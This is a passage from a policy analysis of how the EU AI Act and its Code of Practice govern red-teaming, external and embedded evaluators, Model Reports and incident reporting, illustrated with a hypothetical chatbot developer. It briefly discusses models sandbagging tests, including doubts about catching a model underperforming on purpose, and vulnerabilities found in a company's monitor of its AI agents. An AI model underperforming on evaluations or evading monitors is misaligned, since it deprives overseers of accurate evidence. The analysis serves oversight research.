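The team must also decide whether the chatbot may lie, because changing someone's mind with an honest argument is not the harm the Code describes. It must choose how long to wait before asking the volunteers for their opinions again, because a change of opinion that fades when the session ends will affect few votes.

A scenario resolves only some of these questions. Official guidance would also have to specify which measure a developer should use, how many volunteers are enough and how large a change in opinion should cause concern. That guidance does not seem to exist yet. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the panel was still discussing the scope of its work on harmful manipulation on 23 November 2026.

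### How much testing the AI Office can demand

The AI Office would learn more from the experiment with volunteers than from the count of messages, but that does not automatically entitle it to demand the experiment. Under the principle of proportionality, a measure taken by an EU authority must be suitable for its purpose, necessary, and not excessive for what it achieves. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, *Science*, February 2026) gives the most developed account of what this means for AI tests.

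The Joint Research Centre's *New paper in Science* (2026) explains that the paper grew out of the April 2025 workshop. Nine of its 22 authors work at the AI Office and two at the Joint Research Centre. They wrote in a personal capacity, so the paper does not commit the AI Office, but it is probably the best available guide to how the office's technical staff think about the question.

The three steps can be written compactly. Let I(e) be the information that a test e gives about a risk, and B(e) the burden of running it:

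- **Suitable:** I(e) is at least some minimum level.
- **Necessary:** no other test gives at least as much information as e for a lower burden.
- **Balanced:** B(e) does not clearly outweigh the value of I(e), given how dangerous the model may be.

For the first step, Mougan and colleagues propose that a test should be realistic, sensitive enough to detect changes in performance, specific to the risk, and rigorous as a measurement. The burden of a test includes money, computing and staff time, and intrusion, such as access to sensitive parts of the model. The notation makes the comparison look more exact than it is, because information about a risk cannot be reduced to one number. One test may be more realistic and another more reliable, and someone has to judge whether the difference matters.

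The paper compares three sets of hacking tests as an example. HonestCyberEval is cheap and shows the model which lines of code contain the flaw. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to manage a real attack, but one that succeeds may still be harmless. BountyBench is closer to the conditions security experts work in and costs more to set up. CyberGym covers the largest and most varied collection of flaws and appears to be the most expensive. According to the paper, all three are useful, and a regulator could start with the cheap one and require more testing only if the model does well or the result is unclear.

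OpenAI's browser test of Astra, which took 41 hours with up to 64 subordinate agents, would be a harder case if the AI Office wanted a competitor to run the same test on its own model.

The test is specific because it follows an attacker's path from an unknown flaw to a working attack. It is realistic if the team attacks the browser's official release from the start instead of a test copy. It is not sensitive enough if the team records only success or failure, because a model that found a flaw but could not exploit it would score the same as one that found nothing. A single run is also not rigorous enough, because a failure could be bad luck. The AI Office could fix both problems by requesting several runs and a log of partial progress, but this would add to the burden.

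The competitor might offer to run BountyBench instead, or to stop the browser test after one day. Both would be cheaper, but neither would be as effective. A good score on BountyBench would not establish that the model can break a heavily defended browser, and a one-day limit would have missed Astra's first success. The full test therefore passes the necessity step, but it would fail if the competitor could show that, say, eight agents get the same result as 64.

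Whether the test's burden is proportionate depends on the model. If the model has already done well on hacking tests that need fewer resources, two days of computing and expert supervision is a modest effort to learn whether it can attack such widely used software. Even several runs would fit within the 20 business days that the Code gives as an example. If the model cannot exploit a flaw when shown the exact lines of code, requiring the test would be excessive.

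Mougan and colleagues would also weigh the burden of testing against a provider's capacity, while considering how far its constraints are "self-inflicted". On that reasoning, a company that has announced an imminent release could not object that it has no time for the test. The researchers give considerable weight to precaution, which favours further testing until the evaluators are confident of their estimate. A small firm with a dangerous model should therefore not expect to avoid a hard test because of its size alone.

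Starting with tests that need few resources has a serious weakness, because weak elicitation or sandbagging can make a capable model fail them. If a poor score on the first test lets a developer skip the second, the developer has less reason to try hard on the first. The AI Office would need to insist on strong elicitation at this first stage, where developers might expect to do the least.

The paper does not set the minimum level of information or say when two tests are equally effective, and it calls for research on both. Two officials could follow all three steps and reach different conclusions about the browser test, though they would have to say which step they disagreed on.

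### Who has influence

Much of the argument over influence concerns the drafting of the Code. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the campaign group LobbyControl, found that the chairs held separate workshops for model developers. Fifteen US companies made up nearly half of those invited. About 350 other organisations, including civil society groups, universities and smaller firms, could not attend. In the general meetings, they could not unmute themselves, so they submitted written questions in advance and voted for one another's questions. According to sources, they never received the promised minutes of the developers' workshops. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, when, according to one participant, the organisers said that only minor changes were still possible.

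The Commission rejected the accusation. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said that "no one received any 'structural favouring'" and that everyone had the same opportunity to take part through the same channels (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). This reply is hard to reconcile with workshops that were open only to developers. A better defence of those workshops is that the chairs had to find out whether a proposed test was technically possible, and often only the developers knew. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain called the arrangement a possible compromise, since the Act did not oblige the AI Office to include civil society at all. But without minutes, nobody else could check what the developers had told the chairs.

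The clearest sign of possible influence is that Google and Microsoft asked in identical words for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to become an optional risk, and the third draft made it one. Developers therefore have no automatic duty to red-team their models for it. The timing does not prove that the lobbying caused the change. The chairs may have had a legal reason, since the Act ties systemic risk to the abilities of the most advanced models, and much weaker software can also discriminate.

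Campaigners also objected to the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. Wavestone, which led the group, had been promoting Microsoft's AI products to French companies. Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said the consultants organised meetings and summarised written comments for the drafting, which could affect what the chairs noticed. Kroet (2025) reports in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that campaign groups prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, cautioned that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest.

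Industry also had complaints. Google told the Commission that other stakeholders heavily outnumbered developers, which was true of the list of participants but not of the separate workshops. The trade association CCIA Europe (2024) objected that participants had only ten days to review the first draft, and questioned how anyone could have taken account of hundreds of responses in the next two weeks. Short deadlines are much harder for a charity with one person following the whole process than for a company with a large policy department.

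Since then, developers have gained a standing forum in the taskforce. Small firms can join it by signing the Code, which also allows them simpler ways to comply. Civil society groups cannot join because they have no models and so cannot sign the Code. Their nearest equivalent is the Advisory Forum, which first met in June 2026 and advises on the whole Act. In November it elected Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe to represent its non-commercial views, and Catarina Nunes Santos of the Portuguese company Starkdata to represent its commercial ones. The European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting* lists AI companions and AI agents as the topics members worked on that day. Red-teaming methods may come up under either topic, but the companies in the taskforce discuss the testing rules directly.

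People who might be harmed have the least access to the AI Office's work on testing methods. The AI Office chose participants for its July workshop by their record in testing models or writing about AI governance. An association of fraud victims would have neither, though its members could tell a red team when they began to believe the caller. Under the Code, signatories recognise the importance of consulting "expert or lay representatives of civil society". This encourages developers to consult such people but does not give those consulted a say in the test. The AI Office could invite a few of them to comment on scenarios, where technical experience matters less than in designing attacks.

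### What is binding, and how the Code changes

The Act binds every provider, while the Code is voluntary. The European Commission says it will focus on whether signatories keep to the Code, while providers that do not sign must explain how their own measures meet the Act, for example by comparing them with the Code point by point. Non-signatories may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

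Guidance from the AI Office is formally weaker, yet it can change what a signatory has to do. The Safety and Security chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, is to be interpreted in accordance with the office's guidance on the Act. The chapter also requires testing that is "at least state-of-the-art". If the workshops help to establish a better way to test for manipulation, signatories may have to adopt it even though the text of the Code has not changed. No body is responsible for announcing when a new method has become the state of the art, so a developer and the AI Office could disagree about it for months.

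The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, so the first review is due by about July 2027. It can also facilitate updates between reviews if the technology or the risks change. Signatories are then invited to sign the new text, and they may withdraw from the Code at any time. This gives developers considerable bargaining power over stricter testing rules, because if the largest companies refused to sign a demanding revision, the AI Office would have to assess each of them separately.

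The chairs of the safety chapter foresaw that two years might be too long. When they finished in July 2025, they recommended regular reviews, continuous guidance and, in very rare cases, emergency updates that could take effect immediately. The Commission has adopted regular reviews and continuous guidance. Its published procedure does not mention emergency updates, and inviting companies to sign each new version would delay such an update. The chairs cited OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models. Sixteen months later, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and the first review had not yet taken place.

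As of early December 2026, the EU appears to have no official protocol for red-teaming. The Commission's accounts of its recent workshops and meetings do not mention one, and the scientific panel has only begun to define its work on evaluations. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, could serve as a template for the AI Office. The report interprets the Code's general rules on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk and turns the main one into a detailed checklist. A similar checklist for Appendix 3 could spell out what a red team must attempt and record, and the AI Office could publish it as guidance without waiting for the 2027 review.

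## Who checks the developer's tests

Suppose Larkfield's red team reports to the head of product, who has promised customers a launch date. She decides whether the team gets another week to follow a promising lead, and she would also have to explain the delay. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) encourages companies to have different people oversee the red team and manage the launch, and it also requires outside testing for many models.

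### Separate jobs inside the company

Measure 8.1 of the Code requires signatories to define who is responsible for four tasks in managing systemic risk. A company is presumed to comply if it divides them roughly as follows.

| Task | Who holds it | What it would involve at Larkfield |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | The executives who run research and product | Repairing the chatbot and managing the remaining risk |
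| Support and monitoring | An executive with no responsibility for research or product, such as a chief risk officer | Assessing the risk and checking the repairs |
| Assurance | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help as appropriate | Telling the board whether the testing process is sound |
| Oversight | A committee of the board | Supervising how the executives handle the risk |

A company may organise itself differently, but it then cannot rely on the presumption and has to show that its responsibilities are clear. Smaller firms can use simpler arrangements, such as a single board member instead of a committee.

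Under this division, the chief risk officer would decide whether Larkfield's red team gets its extra week. However, she and the head of product probably answer to the same chief executive, who may want the launch just as much. She also needs her own resources, because she cannot promise a long test if she has to borrow chips from the research department. Measure 8.2 therefore covers computing power and access to information as well as staff and money. The European Commission's October 2026 report on these rules concentrates on Measure 8.1, which the Commission thinks most needs clarification.

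Measure 8.3 adds examples of a healthy attitude to risk. These include anonymous surveys finding that staff are comfortable raising concerns, and the company not retaliating against employees who take well-founded concerns about systemic risk to an authority. A tester whose manager ended an exercise too early could then take the matter to an authority.

### Internal audit

A board gets most of its information about a company from the executives it supervises. Internal auditors give it a second source by reporting directly to it on whether the company's controls work. Listed companies and financial firms normally have them. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) found little evidence that checks on AI developers went beyond particular models and security certificates to cover how the whole company manages risk.

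Audits can be divided into three levels. A model-level audit examines the model's abilities and safeguards. A system-level audit covers the technical controls around the model, such as logs, access restrictions and incident response. A governance-level audit examines who can approve or stop a release. Model-level audits give the most direct evidence of danger, but they cost the most, interfere most with releases and go out of date fastest as attackers find new methods. Governance audits are cheaper and stay valid for longer, but on their own they would miss a great deal, since a well-run release committee can still make a bad decision if it relies on a poor test.

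An auditor could learn a lot about Larkfield's red-teaming without attacking the chatbot. She could check that the version the team tested is the version on sale, that someone measured the grader's errors, and that the log records why the team stopped. She could also see from the software settings that the automated program never attacked across several conversations. She would need technical records for all of these checks. If Larkfield gave her only its policies and organisation chart, she could confirm that it has a rule about keeping logs, but not that anyone followed it.

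Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so roughly three would be released between yearly audits. They also discuss quarterly, continuous and ad hoc audits, which give fresher evidence but take more of the safety team's time. The auditor should probably arrive after the red team has finished its attacks, because testers may be less candid if they feel audited.

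Gomez and colleagues see advantages in a mixed team, with an employee in charge and outside specialists for particular jobs. The company can then draw on outside expertise while restricting its most sensitive material to its own staff. The arrangement depends on the board acting on bad news, which it may not do in a fast-moving company still run by its founders.

### When outsiders must test

Recital 114 of the AI Act lets a provider choose between internal and external testing, but Appendix 3.5 of the Code is stricter for companies that sign it. They must have independent external evaluators, as well as their own team, test the model for each systemic risk unless one of two exemptions applies. This partly restores Parliament's proposal to make outside experts compulsory, which negotiators dropped from the Act.

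The evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and proper information security, and they must agree to protect commercial secrets. They must be financially, operationally and managerially independent of the developer and reach their conclusions free from its control. The developer must give them adequate access, information and time, by the same standards as its internal team. The developer may not store or analyse their prompts and the model's replies without permission, which makes it harder to train the next model on those prompts.

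In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared what developers had offered outside testers, relying largely on the companies' own survey answers.

| Developer and model | Longest continuous access before release | Deepest access to the model | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Two to three weeks | Helpful-only or base version, no filters | Company approval needed for work done before release |
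| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Three to five weeks | Prompts and replies, with safety filters off | Google's staff rated the severity of the findings and wrote the reports |
| xAI, Grok 4 | More than five weeks | Helpful-only or base version | After company review, with possible redactions |

The institute found no mention of such testing for the Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba models it examined. OpenAI's longest test fell short of the 20 business days in the Code's example, and others were much shorter. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A year later, Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra, which suggests that testing time has not reliably increased.

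After a model's release, Measure 3.5 also requires signatories to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, to its chain of thought if available, and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally may not delay publication by more than 30 business days. These evaluators have a stronger right to publish than many pre-release testers have had, but the public is already using the model by the time they test it.

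### How developers could overuse the exemptions

The first exemption covers a "similarly safe or safer" model, which the developer compares with an older reference model. It applies risk by risk, so a model might need outside tests for hacking but not for biological weapons. The exemption has a sensible purpose, because if Larkfield releases a smaller, cheaper version of a chatbot that outsiders have already examined, a second full examination would take up the time of scarce evaluators and probably find little.

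A developer can use the exemption only if it foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant "light-weight benchmarks", apart from a negligible margin of error. The developer must also be unaware of any other difference that would materially increase the risk, and must leave a wide enough safety margin for what it does not know.

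The comparison therefore depends heavily on quick tests that the developer runs itself. Weak elicitation or deliberate underperformance by the model would lower the new score and make the exemption easier to get. Quick tests can also miss the kind of ability that Astra showed when it broke into a browser after 29 hours.

Developers could also abuse the choice of reference model. A model on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 can serve as a reference without having completed the Code's assessment if the developer knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable. A later model can serve as a reference only if the developer has completed the full assessment and given the AI Office a Model Report.

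Small improvements could also add up. The Code lets developers disregard minor increases in capability that do not materially increase the risk. If each of five successive models were 3% more capable than the one before and served as the reference for the next, the fifth would be about 13% more capable than the first. A strict reading would prevent this, because a reference model must have completed the full assessment, but a developer might argue that an assessment with a permitted exemption still counts as complete. The AI Office could prevent this build-up by requiring developers to compare every new model with one that outsiders have tested.

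A wrong decision here is serious because the same exemption also removes the duty to give evaluators free access after release. A single judgement by the developer can therefore remove both outside checks for that risk.

The second exemption applies if the developer searches early but fails to appoint a qualified evaluator. The Code's example of a proper search is a public call that stays open for 20 business days. A developer that uses this exemption must take the missing evidence into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, but the Code does not specify how much extra caution this requires. The developer could conclude that its safety margin was already large enough and release the model as planned.

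Larkfield could make its search for evaluators fail without refusing anyone. It might offer three days of access over a public holiday, low pay and a contract that forbids publication. No serious evaluator would apply, and Larkfield could truthfully report that its call had stayed open for four weeks. Since evaluators are entitled to adequate time and access, a search on those terms should not count as genuine. To enforce this, the AI Office would need to see the terms, whom Larkfield approached and why they declined.

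### What more access reveals

Two equally skilled evaluators can reach different conclusions because one sees more of the model. A taxonomy Charnock and colleagues published in January separates access to the model, information about it and time to test it, then combines the first two into three levels.

| Level | What evaluators can do and know | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|
| 1, "black-box" | Send prompts and read replies, sometimes with the chain of thought; minimal information | A minor update or a low-risk model |
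| 2, "grey-box" | Also see some internal values, such as the probabilities of possible next words; substantial information | A significant jump in capability |
| 3, "white-box" | Examine all the internal calculations and train the model further; comprehensive information | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the result |

Suppose two chatbots each refuse the same request for help with fraud 100 times. At the first level, they look equally safe. At the second, the probabilities might show that one came close to complying each time. At the third, an evaluator could train away the refusals to find out whether the models have any dangerous skill. Further training could also help with a model that underperforms on purpose, which matters more now that OpenAI doubts it could reliably catch Astra doing so.

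Information can help outside testers as much as technical access does. If Larkfield told an outside team that its internal tests had covered only attacks within single conversations, the team could start with attacks that span several. Without that information, the team might spend most of a short test repeating attacks that Larkfield had already tried.

Deeper access also carries security risks. Evaluators who know how a filter works could leak a way around it, and someone with a helpful-only model could use it for a real cyberattack. Researchers have worked out hidden details of a model's design from its word probabilities alone. An evaluator who tests for several companies may unintentionally pass one developer's methods to another. Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage these risks with temporary accounts, records of everything an evaluator opens, and software that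 permits certain analyses without handing over the model. Some of the more ambitious tools are not ready for routine use at this scale, and all of them take up staff time in the busy period before a release.

The three levels are only a proposal, although the proposal links them to the Code's terms "best practice", "state of the art" and "more innovative". Appendix 3.4 already calls for deeper access where appropriate, so a developer that only let testers send prompts and read replies for its most capable model would need to explain why.

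### Scoring the evaluators

Developers choose their own external evaluators, so they could favour friendly or inexperienced ones. To make that harder, the AI Office wants to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence. It presented a proposal on 15 July 2026 to 19 of the 20 organisations it had selected. According to the European Commission's account of 21 October, evaluators should know the relevant field, have the skills to test for systemic risk, and be free from the developer's managerial, financial and operational influence.

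The participants mostly welcomed the plan but also raised concerns. They suggested clarifying the scoring system and the criteria for financial and management independence.

Financial independence is difficult to score because the developer often pays for the tests. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it compensates its evaluators for their time. Payment for one test need not make an evaluator dependent, but the prospect of losing most of its income might. If one evaluator earned 80% of its income from a single developer and another earned 20% from each of four, the second could afford to lose one of them as a client. But it would still earn 80% of its income from the industry and might not want a reputation for being difficult.

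If the AI Office disqualified every evaluator that depends on developers' money, few might remain, and more developers could truthfully claim the exemption for having searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. A graded score for independence would let the AI Office accept a less independent evaluator while giving its findings less weight. If the AI Office published the scores, it could also point to qualified evaluators whom a developer had never approached.

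Evaluators with a visible record would score higher, but some good evaluators lack one because their best work is confidential. The European Commission has put this problem on the agenda for its January 2027 workshop, along with whether a regulator should grade evaluators who work inside companies. The July proposal concerned evaluators that developers engage. The Commission specified in its invitation that the proposal did not cover the experts the Commission may appoint for its own evaluations.

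### Evaluators inside the company

An outside tester normally sees the model but not the decisions made about it. Embedded evaluators, who usually work in the developer's offices, can see both. They could read Larkfield's red-team log, ask the testers why they had stopped, and learn that the head of product had wanted the computers back.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two early trials. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. They could not question the model involved or examine the relevant infrastructure data directly. They also had so much material that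 they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

Anthropic then announced a larger arrangement on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators*, and OpenAI described its plans for one in mid-November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR employees | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
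| Access and scope | Access like an employee's | Each organisation works within an agreed scope |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports | The organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can request delays |

Anthropic's terms look better for following an unexpected lead, because an agreed scope can exclude the area that needs investigating. OpenAI's arrangement brings in more kinds of expertise, including Goodfire's work on the internal mechanisms of models. The effect of the redaction rights depends largely on how the companies use them. Almost everything inside a developer is confidential in some sense, so OpenAI's category could become very wide, and "narrow" could also be interpreted broadly in a dispute. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators keep editorial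 control, state whether each redaction affects their conclusions, and publish detailed reports at least every quarter.

Anthropic gives METR more access and broader rights to publish than it gives its other evaluators. It compares the METR staff to resident bank examiners, although an examiner works for a public authority with legal powers, whereas Anthropic chose METR and offered the access voluntarily. METR has still shown that it will criticise Anthropic, as it did that same month in its review of the company's risk report.

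Embedded evaluators would not replace the outside tests in Appendix 3.5. Charnock and colleagues want them to start with the monitoring of a company's internal AI agents, the limits on what those agents can do, and the model's alignment. A specialist in biological weapons would still have to test whether the model helps a novice. The two kinds of check could support each other, because an embedded evaluator could check whether the specialist had received the right version of the model and everything the developer knew about it.

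Working on site is in one way safer than remote access, because the developer can control what leaves the building. But evaluators will also overhear things unrelated to their task. One remedy is a cooling-off period before they may work for a competitor. This would worsen the shortage of experienced evaluators. The same organizations already keep appearing. METR is part of both new arrangements, and Apollo had tested models for both companies before. If each assessment barred its staff from working with the next developer for a year, the field would need far more people to do the same work.

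The AI Office has not yet settled what it expects from embedded evaluators. Its January workshop will discuss how long they should stay, who resolves disputes about scope, and on what grounds a developer may redact or delay a report.

Hungary wants governments to go further. *Tanács Zoltán* (Bede, 2026) reports that in October 2026 it published an informal paper proposing a Frontier AI Safety Team of EU experts. The experts could join a company's work during development and testing, assess the risks and, if necessary, slow down or stop a dangerous model. Zoltán Tanács, the Hungarian minister for science and technology, argued on 1 December that companies' voluntary commitments were not enough.

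This team would have the power to stop a model, unlike METR at Anthropic, whose influence depends on what it publishes and whether the company listens. It would also act before a model reaches the market, where the AI Act is weakest, so it would probably need new legislation. It would have to recruit from the same small pool of experts as the developers, the evaluators and the AI Office. Martino Lena considers such access necessary but only a first step, because developers would still largely define what counts as safe. An EU expert at Larkfield could confirm that the red team had followed its protocol exactly, but would still have no agreed standard for deciding whether eight days of resistance was enough.

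## What developers must report to the AI Office, and when

Officials at the AI Office will normally learn about Larkfield's red-teaming from a document that Larkfield wrote. The document's contents, and whether Larkfield sends it without being asked, depend mostly on whether Larkfield has signed the Code of Practice.

### The legal minimum

Annex XI of the AI Act lists the technical documentation that providers of general-purpose models must keep, and its second section adds items for models with systemic risk. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, these items include a detailed description of the provider's evaluation strategies and results, with the criteria, metrics and method for identifying limitations. They also include a detailed description, "where applicable", of the measures for "internal and/or external adversarial testing (e.g. red teaming)".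 The words "where applicable" should not exempt a provider from describing this testing, because Article 55 requires it for every model with systemic risk.

Read literally, the item on red-teaming covers only the testing arrangements, such as who attacked the model and how, while the results come under the item on evaluation. A provider that wanted to disclose little could describe its red team at length and summarize the team's findings in a single figure.

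Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* explains that providers must keep this file up to date but have to hand it over only when the AI Office or a national authority asks. Under the Act alone, a company could therefore sell a model for a year before any official read about its red-teaming. Even without a request, providers must notify the Commission that a model has crossed the threshold for systemic risk, and they must report serious incidents.

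The Code adds regular reporting. Its safety chapter (Samwald et al.) requires signatories to give the AI Office their Framework, and to submit a Model Report before placing each model on the market. It also sets deadlines for reporting incidents.

### What goes into the Model Report

Seven measures govern the Model Report. The first five cover its contents, and the other two cover updates and delivery.

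| Measure | What the developer provides | What it tells the AI Office about the red-teaming |
|---|---|---|
| 7.1 | The versions on sale, the topics the model should refuse, and its standing instructions | Whether the team tested the right version, and what counts as a failure |
| 7.2 | The reasons for going ahead | Whether the decision follows from the results |
| 7.3 | Results, methods, sample outputs, testers' resources, safeguards and their limits | Most of the evidence |
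| 7.4 | External evaluators' available reports, or a justification for using no evaluators | Whether outsiders agree |
| 7.5 | Material changes in the wider risks, such as a less readable chain of thought | Whether familiar test methods still work |
| 7.6 | Updates | Whether the results are still current |
| 7.7 | Access to the report without redactions, unless national security law requires them | How much of the evidence officials can read |

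Measure 7.3 calls for all evaluation results that are "relevant to understanding the systemic risks". For each evaluation, the developer has to describe the tasks, how it ran and scored them, and how it elicited the model's abilities. It must also compare scores across versions and settings. Larkfield could not report only that its finished chatbot refused direct requests; it would also have to include the results for the helpful-only version. Separately, the developer must compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the fully elicited model.

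Where applicable, the report compares the model's scores with human baselines. For example, the helpful-only version might give a fraudster good answers to 18 of the 20 questions that suspicious bank customers usually ask. That score would be much more worrying if novices with a search engine managed 6 than if they managed 17.

The developer must also describe the access and other resources it gave its own testers and any external evaluators. The external evaluators may instead send their part of this information directly to the AI Office, so an evaluator that had only three days to test the model could report that in its own words.

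Under Measure 7.2, the developer must explain in detail why it considers the risks acceptable, what safety margins it used and how it made the decision. It must also list the foreseeable conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold. For example, Larkfield might write that its reasoning depends on a filter that recognises when several accounts belong to the same person. If someone later defeated the filter, Larkfield would find it hard to argue that the report needs no update.

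The developer decides which results are "relevant". The Code does not explicitly require the grader's error rates or the reason for stopping the test, although a proper account of how the test ran would include both. Small and medium-sized companies may give less detail if their size and capacity make this necessary.

### Why five samples are not enough

The Model Report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Officials can then read what the model wrote and decide whether they agree with the grader.

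Five random samples are very unlikely to reveal a rare failure. If 1% of attacks succeed, the chance of seeing a success in five samples is 1 − 0.99^5, or about 5%. The AI Office would need about 300 samples for a 95% chance. The Code partly addresses this by requiring the developer to add any record that materially helps explain a risk. The AI Office can also ask for a "sufficiently large number" of further random samples.

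The result also depends on what the developer counts as one evaluation. If Larkfield treats its 30,000 automated attempts and 400 manual conversations as a single evaluation, there is a 94% chance that all five samples will be automated attempts. Officials would then see none of the manual conversations, which produced the most important finding. Larkfield should sample the two separately, and the AI Office could require this in guidance.

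### A timeline for one model

Suppose Larkfield has signed the Code and learns on Monday 1 February 2027 that its next model will cross the threshold of 10^25 operations. It plans to launch the model on 1 June. These are the latest dates for each step, except for the testing period and the September update, whose dates Larkfield chooses.

| Date | What Larkfield does | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 15 February 2027 | Notifies the Commission | Within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold |
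| 15 March | Confirms its Framework | Within four weeks of notifying, and at least two weeks before launch |
| 22 March | Gives the AI Office the full Framework | Within five business days of confirming it |
| 5 to 30 April | Runs the red-team exercise | The Code's example of at least 20 business days |
| 1 June | Launches the model and delivers the Model Report | By the time the model goes on the market |
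| 22 June | Delivers the full report, if it has used the permitted delay | Up to 15 business days late, with an interim report in the meantime |
| 13 September | Delivers an update that it confirmed on 6 September | Within five business days of confirming it |
| 13 March 2028 | Delivers the next regular update | At least every six months for its most capable models |
| 1 June 2028 | Reassesses its Framework | Every 12 months after launch, or sooner if there is reason to doubt it |

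The AI Office receives the Framework more than two months before the Model Report. The Framework must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. The AI Office therefore knows what Larkfield considers too dangerous before Larkfield has tested for it, which makes the later results easier to judge. Larkfield may change this threshold afterwards, but it has to record how and why in a changelog.

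The AI Office may receive the Model Report on the day the public gets the model, so officials have no guaranteed time to read it before launch. The permitted delay makes this worse, because officials could spend three weeks with Larkfield's conclusion that the risks are acceptable but without the test results behind it. Larkfield may use the delay only if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and promptly receives an interim report, but that report needs to cover only the reasons for going ahead and any changes in the wider risks.

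In September, Larkfield wants to let the chatbot remember earlier conversations. This could help a fraudster who splits a request into harmless-looking parts, so Larkfield has to repeat the full risk assessment and finish the updated report before users get the feature, but it may deliver the report up to five business days after confirming it. If the feature goes live on 7 September, users could have it for six days before the AI Office reads about it.

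"Confirmed" means the report has passed the company's own approval procedure, so Larkfield largely controls when the five days begin. The Code's only limit on this is that companies should complete an update within a "reasonable amount of time" after learning that they need one.

Other events can also require an update, such as a serious incident, a near miss, a material change in how people use the model, or a new test method that casts doubt on the old results. The March date in the table assumes that the September update restarts the six-month period. This is a natural reading of "at least every six months", though the Code is not explicit on this point.

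Larkfield can skip the regular update in any of three cases:

- The model's capabilities, behavioural tendencies and practical means of acting, such as its tools, have not changed since the last report.
- Larkfield will launch a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for every systemic risk that Larkfield has identified.

Even if the model is unchanged, Larkfield must update the report when a new attack materially undermines its reasons for considering the model safe. This limits the risk of exempting unchanged models, which attackers may find new ways to exploit. The exemption for a forthcoming launch is easier to misuse. A company could keep expecting to launch in three weeks, and the Code sets no deadline for the overdue report if the launch slips.

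### When a weakness becomes an incident

The AI Act reserves the term "serious incident" for an event in which harm has happened, so a weakness that has not yet led to harm does not qualify. DLA Piper's *European Commission seeks feedback on draft guidance on serious AI incidents* (2025) discusses the definition, which covers an incident or malfunction of an "AI system" that directly or indirectly leads to certain kinds of harm. This wording fits models awkwardly because a model is only one part of a system.

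If a tester at Larkfield gets the chatbot to explain how to commit fraud, the finding belongs in the Model Report. If a criminal gang does the same and empties a customer's account, Larkfield may also have to file an incident report.

The Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code adds specific deadlines, which depend on the type of harm.

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the initial report |
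|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of the model itself | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to physical or mental health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

Developers have longer to report a death than a computer breach, probably because a breach can spread while the company investigates, and it may take longer to establish whether a chatbot contributed to a death. The Code sets these deadlines in days rather than business days, so weekends appear to count.

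The initial report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of its involvement, the company's response, and any action the company recommends to the authorities. While the incident is unresolved, the company sends an intermediate report at least every four weeks. A final report is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution. It adds an analysis of the root cause, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed, and describes any related patterns the company found while monitoring the model. The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

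The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, or suspects it "with reasonable likelihood", which may be long after the incident. A company with poor logs might therefore get more time than a careful one, because it takes longer to notice the connection. To reduce this problem, the Code requires signatories to look for incidents in sources such as police reports, news and social media, and to tell users and business customers about any direct channels for reporting them. The AI Office may also learn of an incident from someone else first. Mätzler notes that the Office has launched a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other providers' models.

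Signatories recognise in the Code that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. This may make early reporting easier, but it does not give them immunity if the report reveals a breach of the law.

### Two findings and where they go

In the first example, Larkfield fixes the vulnerability to split requests that its testers found in April, and describes it in the Model Report. On 8 October 2027, the police tell Larkfield that a gang has used a similar method on the chatbot to take €60,000 from 12 bank customers.

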